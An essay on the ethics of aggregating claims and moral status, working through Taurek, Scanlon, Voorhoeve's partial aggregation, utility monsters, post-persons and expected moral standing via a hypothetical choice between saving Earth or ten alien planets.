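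In a talk published in 2021, after his death, Taurek compared the importance of what happens to people with their ability to sprint. Wu's draft paper *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* develops the comparison. If one person runs the hundred metres in 20 seconds, another in 19 and Usain Bolt in nine, Bolt is faster than either, but it makes no sense to ask whether he is faster than the two combined. Weight adds up across people, but sprinting ability, curiosity and cleverness apparently don't. Wu thinks the moral importance of what happens to someone is more like curiosity than weight, because both importance and curiosity depend on complicated features of that person's point of view.

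The comparison shows that adding claims together needs some justification, but it doesn't show that numbers are irrelevant. A coach who could help either one runner or five has a good reason to help the five, even though nobody can add up their speeds. Wu also admits that a thousand deaths may seem disastrous when a single death does not.

Some of Taurek's opponents try to justify saving the five without adding claims together. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, David's claim balances the claim of one of the five, and the other four claims then break the tie. If the rescuer tosses a coin instead, one of those four can complain that the rescuer is acting as if they weren't there. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, compares this balancing to finding the larger of two sets by pairing off their members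 until one set runs out, which doesn't require counting. He concedes that the complaint alone doesn't show that the rescuer should save the five, since a lottery weighted by numbers would also take account of the four.

These philosophers all discuss whom to rescue, so this example leaves killing aside for now. Suppose that a disaster threatens both Earth and the ten planets, that a rescuer can save only one side, and that everyone has the same amount to lose. Taurek's coin toss gives each side a 50% chance. A weighted lottery gives the planets a chance of 10 in 11, or about 91%. Balancing saves the planets for certain, because the claims of the 8 billion humans balance those of one planet's inhabitants, and the other 72 billion claims remain.

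### Jones and the World Cup

The case against adding claims together seems much stronger when one person has far more at stake than anyone on the other side. T. M. Scanlon gave a famous example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which Bertram quotes in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006). Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, mashing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Nobody can free him without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and a World Cup match with many viewers has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if he waits.

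Scanlon thinks the rescuer should free Jones immediately, however many people are watching. Under his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and each person may object to a principle only on behalf of a single individual. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing fifteen minutes of football and may not add that millions of others would miss it too.

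Bertram doubted that most people would agree about Jones. One of his readers objected that Jones suffers a harm while the viewers only miss a benefit, so someone might free him for that reason and still be willing to add up harms. Some utilitarians can also agree with Scanlon. Rule consequentialists believe that people should follow whichever rules have the best results overall, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many of them would expect those rules to favour Jones.

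Always meeting the strongest individual claim also causes difficulty, as the encyclopedia illustrates with an example based on Parfit's work. Suppose a rescuer can spare either one person a hundred years of agony or a million people a hundred years minus a day of it. The one person has the strongest complaint, so a rescuer who never counts numbers would spare that person and leave the million in agony. To avoid such results, Scanlon allows numbers to count when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one (quoted in Tomlin, 2017, *On limited aggregation*).

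### When does a weaker claim count?

Partial aggregation is the view that weaker claims may be added up against a stronger one only if they are close enough to it in strength. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) gave the most influential version. Voorhoeve (2015) defended it again in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, imagining a health manager who can either save one young adult from fatal appendicitis or help some number of other people. He thinks preventing enough cases of paraplegia should take priority over saving the one life, but preventing mild headaches should not, however many there are.

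His rule works as follows:

1. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim, and claims compete if the manager cannot satisfy them all.
2. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they would be without help.
3. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing against it.
4. The manager should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, with each one weighted by its strength.

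Voorhoeve decides whether a claim is strong enough by asking what people may do for themselves. A claim is relevant if someone who cared about their own interests as much as morality allows, and about a stranger's as little as it allows, could put that claim ahead of the stranger's. A person who must choose between preventing their own paraplegia and saving a stranger's life may prevent the paraplegia, so paraplegia is relevant to death. Saving the stranger instead would be admirable, but it isn't required. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches are irrelevant to death.

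In an online survey of 532 people, 64% gave Voorhoeve's pair of answers. Another 31% would save the life in both cases, and only about 5% thought that enough headaches could outweigh it. Most respondents were philosophy students or members of a philosophy mailing list, so Voorhoeve doesn't treat them as typical. He also notes that in 1990, officials in the US state of Oregon ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness and recommended putting tooth capping ahead of treatment for terminal appendicitis. Daniel Hausman attributed the public outcry that followed to compassion for the dying, but Voorhoeve replies that compassion for each person in turn is part of what supports his rule.

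Some critics suspect that Voorhoeve designed the test to produce the answers he wanted. He accepts that these answers are part of the evidence for the rule. But the test has some independent appeal, because a rescuer who ignores someone's headache can tell that person that they would have had to ignore it too.

### Three groups, and mixed groups

Norcross, Parfit and John Halstead all objected that the way claims of different sizes link together makes preferences circular. Voorhoeve illustrates the objection with invented exchange rates. A thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, and a billion lost fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia. But a lost finger is irrelevant to a death, so one death outweighs a billion lost fingers.

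Planets can form the same circle. Suppose that each planet has 8 billion inhabitants, and that each human would lose 100 units of welfare, each member of a second species 10, and each member of a third species 1. Suppose also that a claim is relevant only if it is at least a fiftieth as strong as the strongest claim against it. Eleven planets of the second species then outweigh Earth, because they would lose 880 billion units in total and Earth would lose 800 billion. In turn, 111 planets of the third species, which would lose 888 billion, outweigh those eleven. But Earth outweighs any number of planets of the third species, because their inhabitants' claims are only a hundredth as strong as a human's and so are not relevant.

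If the rescuer can save any one of the three groups, Voorhoeve's rule favours the second species. If Earth can't be saved, the rule favours the third. So the rescuer needs to find out whether Earth can be saved, even though they won't save it either way. Voorhoeve thinks ordinary morality works like this too. Someone with a spare room may decline to take in an asylum seeker and keep living alone. If they have promised the room to a friend, they may no longer choose to live alone, but they may still take in the asylum seeker instead of the friend. So they should check whether the friend has asked to stay, even if they know they would say no.

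The reply explains why an option that nobody takes can matter, but it helps less when choices come one after another. A rescuer on the way to Earth could switch to the eleven planets, discover that Earth is now out of reach, and switch again to the 111, saving a group that should have lost to Earth. Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve hasn't solved the problems caused by such circles. Joe Horton has also argued against partial aggregation, using cases that involve risk and several decisions. Wu (2021) replies in *Aggregation and Reductio* that the same conflict arises without any risk, and that we should give up the principles about how choices at different times must fit together.

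Tomlin found a different problem, which arises when people on the same side have claims of different strengths. A lifeboat crew is on its way to save 100 people from a mild impairment instead of saving ten others from a severe one. The crew then learns that someone in the group of 100 is dying. If relevance depends on the strongest claim in the choice, the mild impairments no longer count, because they are too minor to weigh against a death. Ten severe impairments outweigh one death, so the crew should now save the ten, even though the only change is that someone in the larger group has more to lose.

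An unusually long-lived human could do the same to Earth. Suppose that 8 billion humans would lose 10 units each and a smaller planet's 1 billion inhabitants would lose 50 each. Earth's total loss would be 80 billion units and the other planet's 50 billion, so the rescuer should save Earth. If one more human would lose 1,000 units, then under the one-fiftieth rule only losses of 20 or more count, so everyone else on Earth drops out of the calculation and the rescuer should save the other planet.

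An alternative is to compare each claim only with the claims on the opposite side, but then adding claims to both sides can help the side that gains far fewer. Suppose that ten severe impairments narrowly outweigh one death, and that we add one mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion to the other. The single mild impairment counts, because the strongest claim against it is a severe impairment, but the billion don't, because the strongest claim against them is a death. This could be enough to change the decision in favour of the dying person.

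Horton's best-known argument also uses mixed groups. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, restates it with invented numbers. Five lost limbs outweigh one death, and a thousand lost fingers outweigh a hundred cases of paraplegia. But if we merge the two losing groups and merge the two winning groups, we should apparently save the merged losers, because the death outweighs the fingers and the paraplegia outweighs the limbs. Whichever merged group we save will contain the losers from one of the two pairings. Hart shows that no version of partial aggregation can avoid this kind of reversal.

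Hart doesn't think this defeats the view. A football team can have the better player in every position and still lose, because players affect how well their teammates play. Claims also affect each other, since losing a finger matters less to the decision when someone is dying. But he rejects any version of the view in which a group can become less worth saving because it gains more and stronger claims than its rival.

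Steuwer has proposed a rule meant to avoid all of these problems. It balances claims against each other, starting with the strongest, and one claim can balance another only if each is relevant to the other. Someone with a strong claim can also veto the counting of claims that are irrelevant to theirs, but only if counting them would prevent their rescue. In the lifeboat case, the hundred mild impairments count in the dying person's favor, so that person has nothing to veto and the boat keeps going.

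So there may be a consistent rule, but it is complicated, and each repair makes it harder to see as a simple matter of respecting individuals. In *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, Wu now argues that no compromise of this kind is stable. He imagines that a broadcast starts a few minutes late for a googol people, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If the delays add up to something enormous, our intuitions about small harms are badly wrong, and we shouldn't rely on them to justify ignoring headaches. If the delays hardly matter even in total, then the importance of what happens to different people probably never adds up. Wu finds it baffling to say that how much the delays matter in total depends on what the alternative was. He accepts that nothing ever adds up, and tries to show that we should still build a playground where more children would use it.

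A defender of partial aggregation could reply that it is a view about whom to help and needn't include any view about how bad a delay is in itself. The defender would then have to accept that a rescuer is sometimes right to bring about the much worse outcome.

### The monster has the strongest claim

In Nozick's utility monster case, adding up welfare across people helps the victims. The monster gains more than anyone else could lose, so its claim is stronger than that of any single victim. The victims' best argument is that their losses add up to more than its gain. Yet critics of utilitarianism often mention the monster together with the separateness of persons, as if both showed what is wrong with adding up welfare.

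Let G be what the monster gains, and let l₁, l₂, …, lₙ be what the victims lose. Total utilitarianism favours the monster only if

G > l₁ + l₂ + … + lₙ

Whenever G is greater than the victims' combined loss, it is also greater than each victim's loss, so a rule that always meets the strongest claim favours the monster as well. Partial aggregation can't do any better for the victims, because it adds up all or some of their claims, and leaving claims out never raises the total.

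The rules lead to different conclusions for weaker monsters. Suppose a being would gain 1,000 units while 8 billion people would lose 10 each. Total utilitarianism forbids sacrificing the people, because their total loss is 80 million times the being's gain. The strongest-claim rule requires sacrificing all 8 billion, and so does partial aggregation with a one-fiftieth threshold, because each person's loss is only a hundredth of the being's gain.

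*Partial Aggregation's Utility Monster* describes a very long-lived being whose vision is slightly blurry for a few minutes each morning. A doctor has one dose of a serum, which could permanently cure the being or save a patient from days of torture-like pain. People who appeal to the separateness of persons usually object to adding up harms across lives but not within one. If the being will live for a trillion years, say, its blurry mornings might add up to a stronger claim than the patient's. And if a claim a hundred times weaker than a competing one is irrelevant, then a being that will live for 100 trillion years should get the serum even if the alternative is to save infinitely many people from torture.

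The post suggests comparing moments of people's lives instead of whole lives. No single blurry morning is anywhere near as bad as torture, so this would protect the patients. But it means giving up the idea that a whole life is the right unit for moral comparisons, which made the separateness of persons seem important. It also wouldn't rule out sacrificing people to Nozick's monster if its pleasures were intense enough at each moment.

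Voorhoeve's rule could protect the victims in one way. In his version, a person's claim is stronger if they would otherwise be worse off, so starving victims could have stronger claims than a happy monster, even if it gains more than they lose. But this protection comes from giving priority to the worse off, which prioritarians also do while adding up everyone's claims.

So Nozick's case is not an objection to adding up different people's claims. According to Chappell, the distinctive idea behind it is that one individual's interests shouldn't outweigh everyone else's. Someone who finds this compelling wants the number of victims to matter more than it does in the utilitarian sum, which is nearly the opposite of what Taurek wanted. The case works better as an objection to letting the size of anyone's gain justify a sacrifice. This fits Nozick's own solution, a side constraint that protects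 each victim however large the monster's claim is and however many others would benefit.

Refusing to add claims together does help against Parfit's monster, the huge population whose members each have very little at stake. Partial aggregation protects a few people with a lot to lose from a multitude with hardly anything to lose by favouring whoever has the strongest individual claims. In the planets case with h = 100s, the humans have the strongest claims.

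### Earth against the planets

The table returns to the rescue version of the planets case. It assumes that a claim is relevant if it is at least a fiftieth as strong as the strongest competing claim, and that only the size of the loss affects a claim's strength.

| Welfare lost per death | Number of planets | Adding everything up | Strongest claim wins | Partial aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
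| h = s | 10 | Save the planets | Tie | Save the planets |
| h = 5s | 10 | Save the planets | Save Earth | Save the planets |
| h = 100s | 10 | Save Earth | Save Earth | Save Earth |
| h = 100s | 1,000 | Save the planets | Save Earth | Save Earth |

In the last row, partial aggregation would favour Earth even against a billion planets. The verdict also changes abruptly at the threshold. If each human has exactly 50 times as much to lose, 51 planets outweigh Earth, but at 51 times as much, no number of planets does. Nobody can measure the welfare of an unknown species accurately enough to tell these two cases apart, yet the lives of any number of sapient beings could depend on the difference.

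Voorhoeve doesn't propose a fixed ratio, and his test probably gives a different result. In the essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, Maria will die unless she reaches a hospital soon. On the way she sees Wilfred, who will die unless she stops to help. It seems permissible for her to drive on. Now suppose that the hospital can give Maria only five more months, while Wilfred would live another 40 years with her help. He has about a hundred times as much to lose, but few people would say that she must stop and die for him. If she may put her own life first, her claim is relevant to his. The same should be true of a non-human with a hundredth as much to lose as a human.

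On this view, one person's loss of life is always relevant to another's. Every claim in the planets case therefore counts, and partial aggregation gives the same answer as adding up all the claims. So at h = 100s, the break-even point is again 100 planets.

"Always" may be too strong. If the hospital could give Maria only one more minute, it is much less clear that she may leave Wilfred to die. *Partial Aggregation's Utility Monster* considers the broader proposal that any sufficiently serious harm is relevant to every other harm, and objects that this only moves the problem to the threshold for seriousness. Some harm, perhaps a broken leg, must fall just short of serious, and the long-lived being's blurry mornings could then outweigh infinitely many broken legs. It also suggests that people may accept the proposal because they can't imagine a harm as much worse than torture as torture is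 than a speck of dust in the eye. But these worries concern minor harms and extreme ratios, and a hundredfold gap between two sapient beings who both want to live involves neither.

Treating the non-humans' claims as relevant doesn't make those claims stronger. With ten planets and h = 100s, the humans' claims still outweigh the non-humans' by 100 to 10. The non-humans' claims would outweigh the humans' only if each life counted equally however much welfare was left in it, and that depends on moral standing, not on whether claims can be added together.

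## Do sapient non-humans count as much as humans, or more?

Killing a 70-year-old seems as wrong as killing a 20-year-old, although the younger victim loses far more. Philosophers call this the equal wrongness thesis. If it covers sapient non-humans, killing one of them is as wrong as killing a human, even at h = 100s. The philosopher Jeff McMahan limits the thesis to killing and allows that the size of each person's loss can matter when choosing whom to rescue.

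The thesis is related to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* calls full moral status, which most people attribute to every ordinary adult human. Nobody may kill, harm or experiment on a being with this status for the sake of others, except perhaps when a very large number of lives are at stake. Some philosophers think the status also gives others strong reasons to help the being and treat it fairly.

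### What gives a being full standing?

Singer, a utilitarian, holds that any sentient being has interests because it can suffer, and that equal interests count equally in every species. But he thinks it is more serious to kill some beings than others. Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, quotes Singer as basing this on self-awareness, rationality, moral sense, autonomy or some mixture of them, which are the traits that make someone a person. Singer also approves of Michael Tooley's definition of persons as beings who can see themselves as continuing over time.

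Kant based moral standing on rational agency, the ability to set one's own goals by reasoning, and thought that only beings with this ability are ends in themselves. Some of his followers extend moral concern beyond such beings. *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing*, for example, draws on his philosophy to argue that painful or fatal experiments on animals are wrong.

Other philosophers appeal to a being's potential, or to the species it belongs to.

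| Proposed ground | Sapient alien | Human infant | Insect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Equal interests count equally | Equal interests count equally | The same, if it can feel |
| Personhood | A person | Not yet a person | Not a person |
| Rational agency | Full standing | Not yet | No |
| Potential for sophisticated thought | Full standing | Full standing | No |
| Belonging to *Homo sapiens* | No | Full standing | No |
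| Belonging to any species with sophisticated adults | Full standing | Full standing | No |

Infants are the main problem for the view that full moral standing requires personhood or rational agency. On that view, an infant may have no more standing than a dog, and the main reasons not to kill it would concern its parents and other people. One response is that infants have full standing because they have the potential to become persons or rational agents, but critics reply that a potential US president has no claim to command the military. The appeal to potential also leaves out people with severe and permanent cognitive impairments.

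Basing moral standing on membership of *Homo sapiens* would cover all of these people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this would give an impaired human higher standing than a Martian with the same impairment, even if healthy adults of both species were equally clever. We could avoid this by including every species whose normal adults are cognitively sophisticated, but then it is unclear why an individual should gain standing from abilities that only other members of its species have. McMahan imagines a "superchimp" with the mind of a ten-year-old child. If superchimps came to outnumber ordinary chimpanzees, the norm for the species would change, and the ordinary chimpanzees would gain standing without changing themselves.

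None of these disputes does much to lower the standing of the planets' inhabitants. Most of them are persons and rational agents, their children have the same potential as human children, and their species qualify if any do. The only ground in the table that excludes them is membership of *Homo sapiens*. The philosopher Stanley Benn treated this as necessary in 1967, but according to *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), few people today would deny full standing to cognitively sophisticated non-humans if they existed.

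Another proposal bases strong protections on relationships, such as belonging to the same species or community. This doesn't fit standing very well, because standing is supposed to give everyone a reason to protect a being. If human infants' protections rested only on their relationships with other humans, a Martian would have no such reason to spare them.

It is also hard to explain why any of these traits should matter so much. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks why a high IQ should limit what others may do to someone. He also asks whether there would be strong reasons to let a being choose between flavours of ice cream if that were the only free choice it could ever make and it would forget the choice immediately. He suspects that what matters is the ability to shape a whole life according to a plan, since only a being with this ability can have or strive for a meaningful life.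 But he admits he hasn't explained why nobody may destroy meaningful lives. The inhabitants of the planets make plans, so they seem to meet his condition as well as humans do.

### More at stake, or counting for more?

A being can have more welfare at stake without having higher standing, as Baum's comparison of humans and chickens showed. So if most people would save a drowning human before a drowning rabbit, that is no evidence that the human has higher standing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

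To see the difference in numbers, let m be how many times as much a unit of welfare counts in a human as in a non-human. Total utilitarians always set m at 1. For anyone who allows other values, killing the non-humans gives the better total only if

m × h > N × s

In the table, one unit is the welfare that one planet of non-humans would lose, and there are ten planets.

| Welfare lost per death | Standing multiplier, m | Earth's weighted loss | The planets' loss | Better total |
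|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 5s | 1 | 5 | 10 | Letting the humans die |
| h = s | 5 | 5 | 10 | Letting the humans die |
| h = 5s | 5 | 25 | 10 | Killing the non-humans |
| h = 100s | 1/20 | 5 | 10 | Letting the humans die |

A fivefold advantage in welfare has the same effect as a fivefold advantage in standing. Neither is enough by itself to justify the killing, but together they justify it by a wide margin. In the last row, the non-humans are super-patients, whose welfare counts 20 times as much as a human's, which cancels most of the humans' hundredfold advantage in welfare.

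In the third row, someone could count the same feeling twice. Suppose a person feels that one human life matters as much as five non-human lives, and explains this by saying that humans have richer lives, so h = 5s. If they then use the same feeling as evidence that humans have higher standing, and set m at 5, they will treat one human as equal to 25 non-humans, with no new evidence for raising the ratio above five.

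Counting a mind's sophistication twice isn't always a mistake, because a more sophisticated mind might have more to lose and also deserve more weight for each unit it loses. But each claim needs its own argument. One test of standing is to keep the stakes equal. Suppose a human and a non-human have equally intense headaches that will last an hour and have no other effects, and a doctor from a third species has one pill. If the doctor ought to give the pill to the human, humans have greater standing and m is greater than 1. If the doctor should toss a coin, humans have no advantage in standing, at least where pain is concerned.

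A single multiplier can't represent every difference in moral standing. Timmer distinguishes between how strong the reasons are to protect a being's interests and rights, and which of those interests and rights count at all. For example, there could be a rule against hurting chickens but no rule against killing them painlessly.

### One standing for all persons, or many levels?

Most defenders of full moral standing hold that everyone with the relevant ability, such as being able to value things, has the same standing, however well they use it. In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Shelly Kagan instead argues that standing rises with a being's psychological capacities.

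A comparison by the philosopher Richard Arneson makes Kagan's side attractive. An ordinary adult sets countless goals, while another being might set only a few in its whole life, choosing between two or three simple options each time. If setting goals is important enough to give someone full standing, it seems strange that such a large difference shouldn't matter. Most of the proposed grounds for moral status come in degrees, so *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that defenders of thresholds should justify both which trait matters and how much of it is enough.

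If moral standing rises with intelligence, cleverer people have a stronger right to life than other people, which hardly anyone accepts. A defender of graded standing could sort minds into a few broad levels and put all ordinary humans on the same one, but the view would then depend on thresholds again.

History is also a reason for caution. Aristotle argued that some people were natural slaves because they lacked foresight and the ability to deliberate, and later defenders of slavery claimed to find similar differences between races. They were wrong about the people they described, and many of them benefited from the mistake. Humans assessing the minds of the planets' inhabitants would have an even stronger motive to rate them low.

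McMahan has considered a compromise in which standing rises with psychological capacity up to a threshold and is equal for everyone above it. This preserves human equality and allows for differences among animals. It gives no reason to rank sapient non-humans below humans, since they are presumably above the threshold too.

Kagan's kind of view might not help humanity much either. Suppose standing were proportional to a score for psychological capacity, and humans scored 100 and the non-humans 80. Then m would be 1.25, and with equal lives ten planets would still outweigh Earth by 10 to 1.25. The result would reverse only if the non-humans scored less than 10, which is hard to believe of sapient beings. If they scored 125, a human's welfare would count for less than theirs.

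### Could there be beings above persons?

If humans count for more than sheep because they have better minds, then beings with still better minds might count for more than humans. The philosopher Nicholas Agar calls such beings post-persons, and Shulman and Bostrom's super-patients would be an example.

Allen Buchanan doubts that any being could have a higher moral status than persons. He accepts that people might greatly improve their minds and bodies, but thinks that all persons have equal status and that no improvement could raise anyone above it. Agar (2013), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, replies that beings below a given level of moral status can't adequately describe what it takes to reach that level. A mouse, for example, has no idea what makes someone a person. People's failure to describe a status higher than personhood is therefore poor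 evidence that none exists, and Agar argues by induction that higher levels do exist.

This weakens Buchanan's position but establishes little else, because there are very few known levels to generalise from. And if humans can never understand the qualifications for a higher level, they also can't check a being's claim to have them.

Most people would divert a runaway trolley away from one human and onto five sheep. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* suggests that, by the same reasoning, beings with higher moral standing than humans ("post-persons") might regard themselves as entitled to eat humans, experiment on them, or kill many of them to save one of their own.

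The conclusion depends on how higher moral standing works. If it only gives a being's welfare more weight, numbers still matter. A post-person whose welfare counted 20 times as much as a human's would outweigh 19 humans with the same amount at stake, but not 21. If those with higher standing may always sacrifice those with lower standing, no number of humans would outweigh one post-person. Post-persons might instead have even stronger protections than humans, while humans kept all of theirs. Killing a post-person would then be worse than killing a human, but a post-person still wouldn't be allowed to kill a human for body parts.

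McMahan worries that humans would become more violable, meaning that harming them would become easier to justify. Douglas (2013) argues that Buchanan fails to remove worries like this. He answers instead that ordinary humans might lose some of their immunity to permissible harm without the distribution of immunity across all beings getting any worse. That is a reason not to object to post-persons on grounds of overall fairness, though any humans who lost immunity would still be worse off. Gray (2020) argues that radically enhanced beings would rank below ordinary humans, not above them.

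Agar concludes that people shouldn't risk creating post-persons. Ingmar Persson accuses him of bias in favour of humans, arguing that if morality really allows post-persons to sacrifice humans to save themselves, there can be no moral objection when they do it. Agar answers that justice puts the interests of the worst off first, and that humans would be the worst off in a mixed world. But this answer is about whether to create post-persons. In the reverse case the superior beings already exist, so the question is whether morality really does allow such a sacrifice.

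### Nozick's visitors

Nozick raised this problem in 1974, a few pages after the utility monster. He asks whether beings from another galaxy could rank above humans in the way people usually think humans rank above animals, and, if so, whether they would be justified in using humans as means. To make the question precise, he describes a scale with three statuses.

- Status 1: nobody may sacrifice or harm the being for any other organism's sake.
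- Status 2: others may sacrifice it for beings higher on the scale, but not for beings at its own level.
- Status 3: others may sacrifice it for beings at its own level or higher.

People tend to assume that animals may be sacrificed for beings at their own level or higher, and that humans may not be sacrificed for anyone. Nozick suggests that humans might instead have a status in between, so that they may be sacrificed for higher beings but not for each other. Both views of humans forbid killing one person to benefit another, so as long as humans never meet a higher being, the views agree on every case that anyone has ever faced. We therefore can't tell which view is true from our confidence that murder is wrong.

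Status 2 differs from a very high value of m. A theory that gave every human life the same enormous worth and maximised the total would allow killing one human to save another, because the total would stay the same. Status 2 forbids this, but allows killing a human for the sake of a higher being.

Nozick then imagines visitors who pass through all the human stages of moral development in childhood and go on through 14 more, which they can't explain to creatures as primitive as humans. They claim that humans may be sacrificed for the visitors' well-being, or at least to preserve their higher capacities, and that they can see this now that they are morally mature. Nozick notes that later stages aren't always better, since senility also comes after the earlier stages of life. But humans who admit that they can be wrong about morality may find it hard to dismiss the visitors altogether. He also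 asks whether a human may sacrifice another human for the visitors' benefit, a question close to the one in the reverse case.

In the planets case, humans are in the visitors' position. The inhabitants of the ten planets may always have believed that nobody could justifiably sacrifice them. If humans rank higher, this belief is false, and nothing in the inhabitants' moral experience would have shown them that it was. But humans have no better evidence about their own place on the scale than the inhabitants have about theirs.

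Williams remembered Nozick as using the visitors to argue for vegetarianism, on the grounds that if people may eat animals because people are cleverer, then sufficiently clever visitors may eat people. These pages don't quite make that argument, though the editor of *The Human Prejudice* thinks they are what Williams had in mind. Williams objects that the argument would challenge only one defence of eating meat, and perhaps not very well. A meat-eater may care about how much an animal understands, rather than how much less it understands than the eater does. On that view, humans understand too much for it to be permissible to eat them, however clever the visitors are.

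This reply is good because it gives a reason to reject the ladder. It also protects the planets' inhabitants, who understand as much as humans do.

Williams's main objection is that humans the visitors planned to eat would be "quite crazy" to argue about whether the visitors had a right to do it. He quotes Max Stirner, a nineteenth-century egoist, who held that a tiger is in the right when it attacks him, and that he is also in the right when he strikes it down. Williams may well be right about what those humans should do, but they could fight back whether or not the visitors were wronging them, so the objection doesn't answer Nozick's question. It also doesn't help a human decide whether to kill 80 billion beings who aren't attacking anyone.

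### Do common principles demote humanity?

The visitors are imaginary, but a similar problem may arise with creatures that already exist. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026), a review essay in *Ethics*, discusses recent books by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane. Its main claim is that if certain widely held ethical principles are correct, recent developments in animal science and computer engineering imply that humanity deserves far less priority than it gets.

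Non-humans could together count for more than humans, whether moral status depends on sentience or on rational agency. Suppose that the concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for pleasure and pain, and that many insects have at least a millionth of a human's capacity. There are about 10^19 insects, so together they would count as much as 10 trillion humans, about 1,250 times the number alive. Suppose instead that anyone who can deliberate consciously at least as well as a human deserves at least equal rights, and that AI systems will soon be able to. If there were enough of these systems, and their interests conflicted with ours, their interests could outweigh ours.

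Birch and Sebo stop well short of this. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch argues that people should take proportionate precautions to avoid causing suffering to any being with a realistic possibility of sentience, including all adult insects. He wants panels of citizens to decide which precautions are proportionate. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong expect such panels to protect human interests. They ask why no ordinary panel would tear down London to prevent the huge number of insect deaths there. They imagine that a visitor from space who knew human science and ethics, and had to balance everyone's interests, might well take a less favourable view of London.

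Sebo's *The Moral Circle* treats several stronger claims as having a real chance of being true, including the claims that insects are moral patients, that all moral patients have an equal stake in life, and that welfare adds up across individuals. If we accept all of these, it seems we should divert a trolley from two ants towards one human stranger. But as the review essay acknowledges, each claim can have a real chance of being true without the combination having one. For example, four independent claims with a 50% chance each have only about a 6% chance of all being true.

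The trolley example depends mostly on the claim that an ant has as large a stake in life as a human. Someone who thinks ants have much narrower welfare ranges than humans can reject that claim and still give an ant's interests the same weight as a human's equal interests.

Sebo also replies that people may have special duties to those they are close to or have harmed, and that they usually know better how to help other humans than how to help insects. In a 2023 article he accepts in principle what he calls the "rebugnant conclusion", that we should choose a population of ants over a population of humans if the ants would have more pleasure in total. But he doubts that insects, most of which die very young, have lives worth living overall. He also thinks that surviving humans could eventually settle other parts of the galaxy and create far more happy creatures than exist now.

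These replies justify protecting humanity for now on the grounds that humans are useful. Sebo accepts that humans might one day have a duty to devote most of their resources to others. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think his practical advice is too mild given his principles. They compare it to advising a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves a little less often.

A defender of human priority could say that humans' sophisticated minds give their interests extra weight. But according to the review essay, more sophisticated AI systems could then outrank humans. It seems "suspiciously self-serving" to claim that humans are just above the threshold that matters and that there is no higher one. This objection is also a problem for Buchanan, although a threshold can be correct even if it favors the people who set it.

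People who accept the conditional can keep the principles and conclude that humanity has overrated itself, or they can treat that conclusion as absurd and give up or qualify the principles. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong disagree, with one tempted by the first option and the other preferring the second.

If, as some views about aggregation hold, tiny claims can't add up to outweigh a human life, then 10^19 insects needn't outweigh anyone. But this wouldn't lower the standing of the planets' inhabitants, whose claims aren't tiny. Their case also doesn't depend on predictions about technology or guesses about insect minds, because they already have at least equal rights if anyone who can deliberate as well as a human deserves them.

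### What to do when standing is uncertain

*Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* considers a rescuer who can save either a human or a post-human, and who thinks the post-human's moral standing is equal to the human's or higher. Saving either is acceptable if their standing is equal, but only saving the post-human is acceptable if its standing is higher. Saving the post-human is therefore acceptable in both cases.

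This works only because there is no chance that the human has the higher standing. If there were some chance, either choice could be wrong, and the rescuer would have to consider how likely each mistake is and how bad it would be.

The usual way to do this is to multiply each possible standing by its probability and add up the results. Suppose that h = 8s and there are ten planets. Someone sets a human's standing at 1, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the non-humans' standing is also 1 and a 40% chance that it is only 0.1. Their expected standing is

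0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64

The ten planets then have an expected loss of 6.4, compared with Earth's 8, so killing the non-humans comes out better. Now suppose the person decides that the non-humans might be super-patients, and moves ten percentage points from equal standing to a standing of 10. The expected standing becomes

0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.54

The planets' expected loss rises to 15.4, so by this calculation it is better to let the humans die. The 10% chance of super-patients accounts for nearly two thirds of that loss.

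The choice of unit matters here, as it did for uncertain welfare. If the person sets a non-human's standing at 1 instead, the same beliefs give humans an expected standing of 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 4.51. Earth's expected loss is then about 36, compared with 10 for the planets, so the calculation again favors killing.

Large numbers cause a different problem. The next table measures weight in humans and uses the review essay's figures for insects, including a 10% chance that they are sentient. The nematode count is the earlier estimate of 10^20, but the chance that nematodes are sentient is invented.

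| Group | Number | Chance of sentience | Weight of each if sentient | Expected weight of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8 billion | Certain | 1 | 8 billion |
| Insects | 10^19 | 10% | One millionth | 1 trillion |
| Nematodes | 10^20 | 0.1% | One millionth | 100 billion |

The insects outweigh humanity by a factor of 125, and even the nematodes do by a factor of more than 12. Humanity would outweigh the nematodes only if the chance that they are sentient were below about 1 in 12,500. Microbes are far more numerous still, so they would outweigh humanity at an even smaller chance of sentience. Sebo calls this problem "Pascal's bugging", after a puzzle in which a stranger promises an enormous reward but is almost certainly lying.

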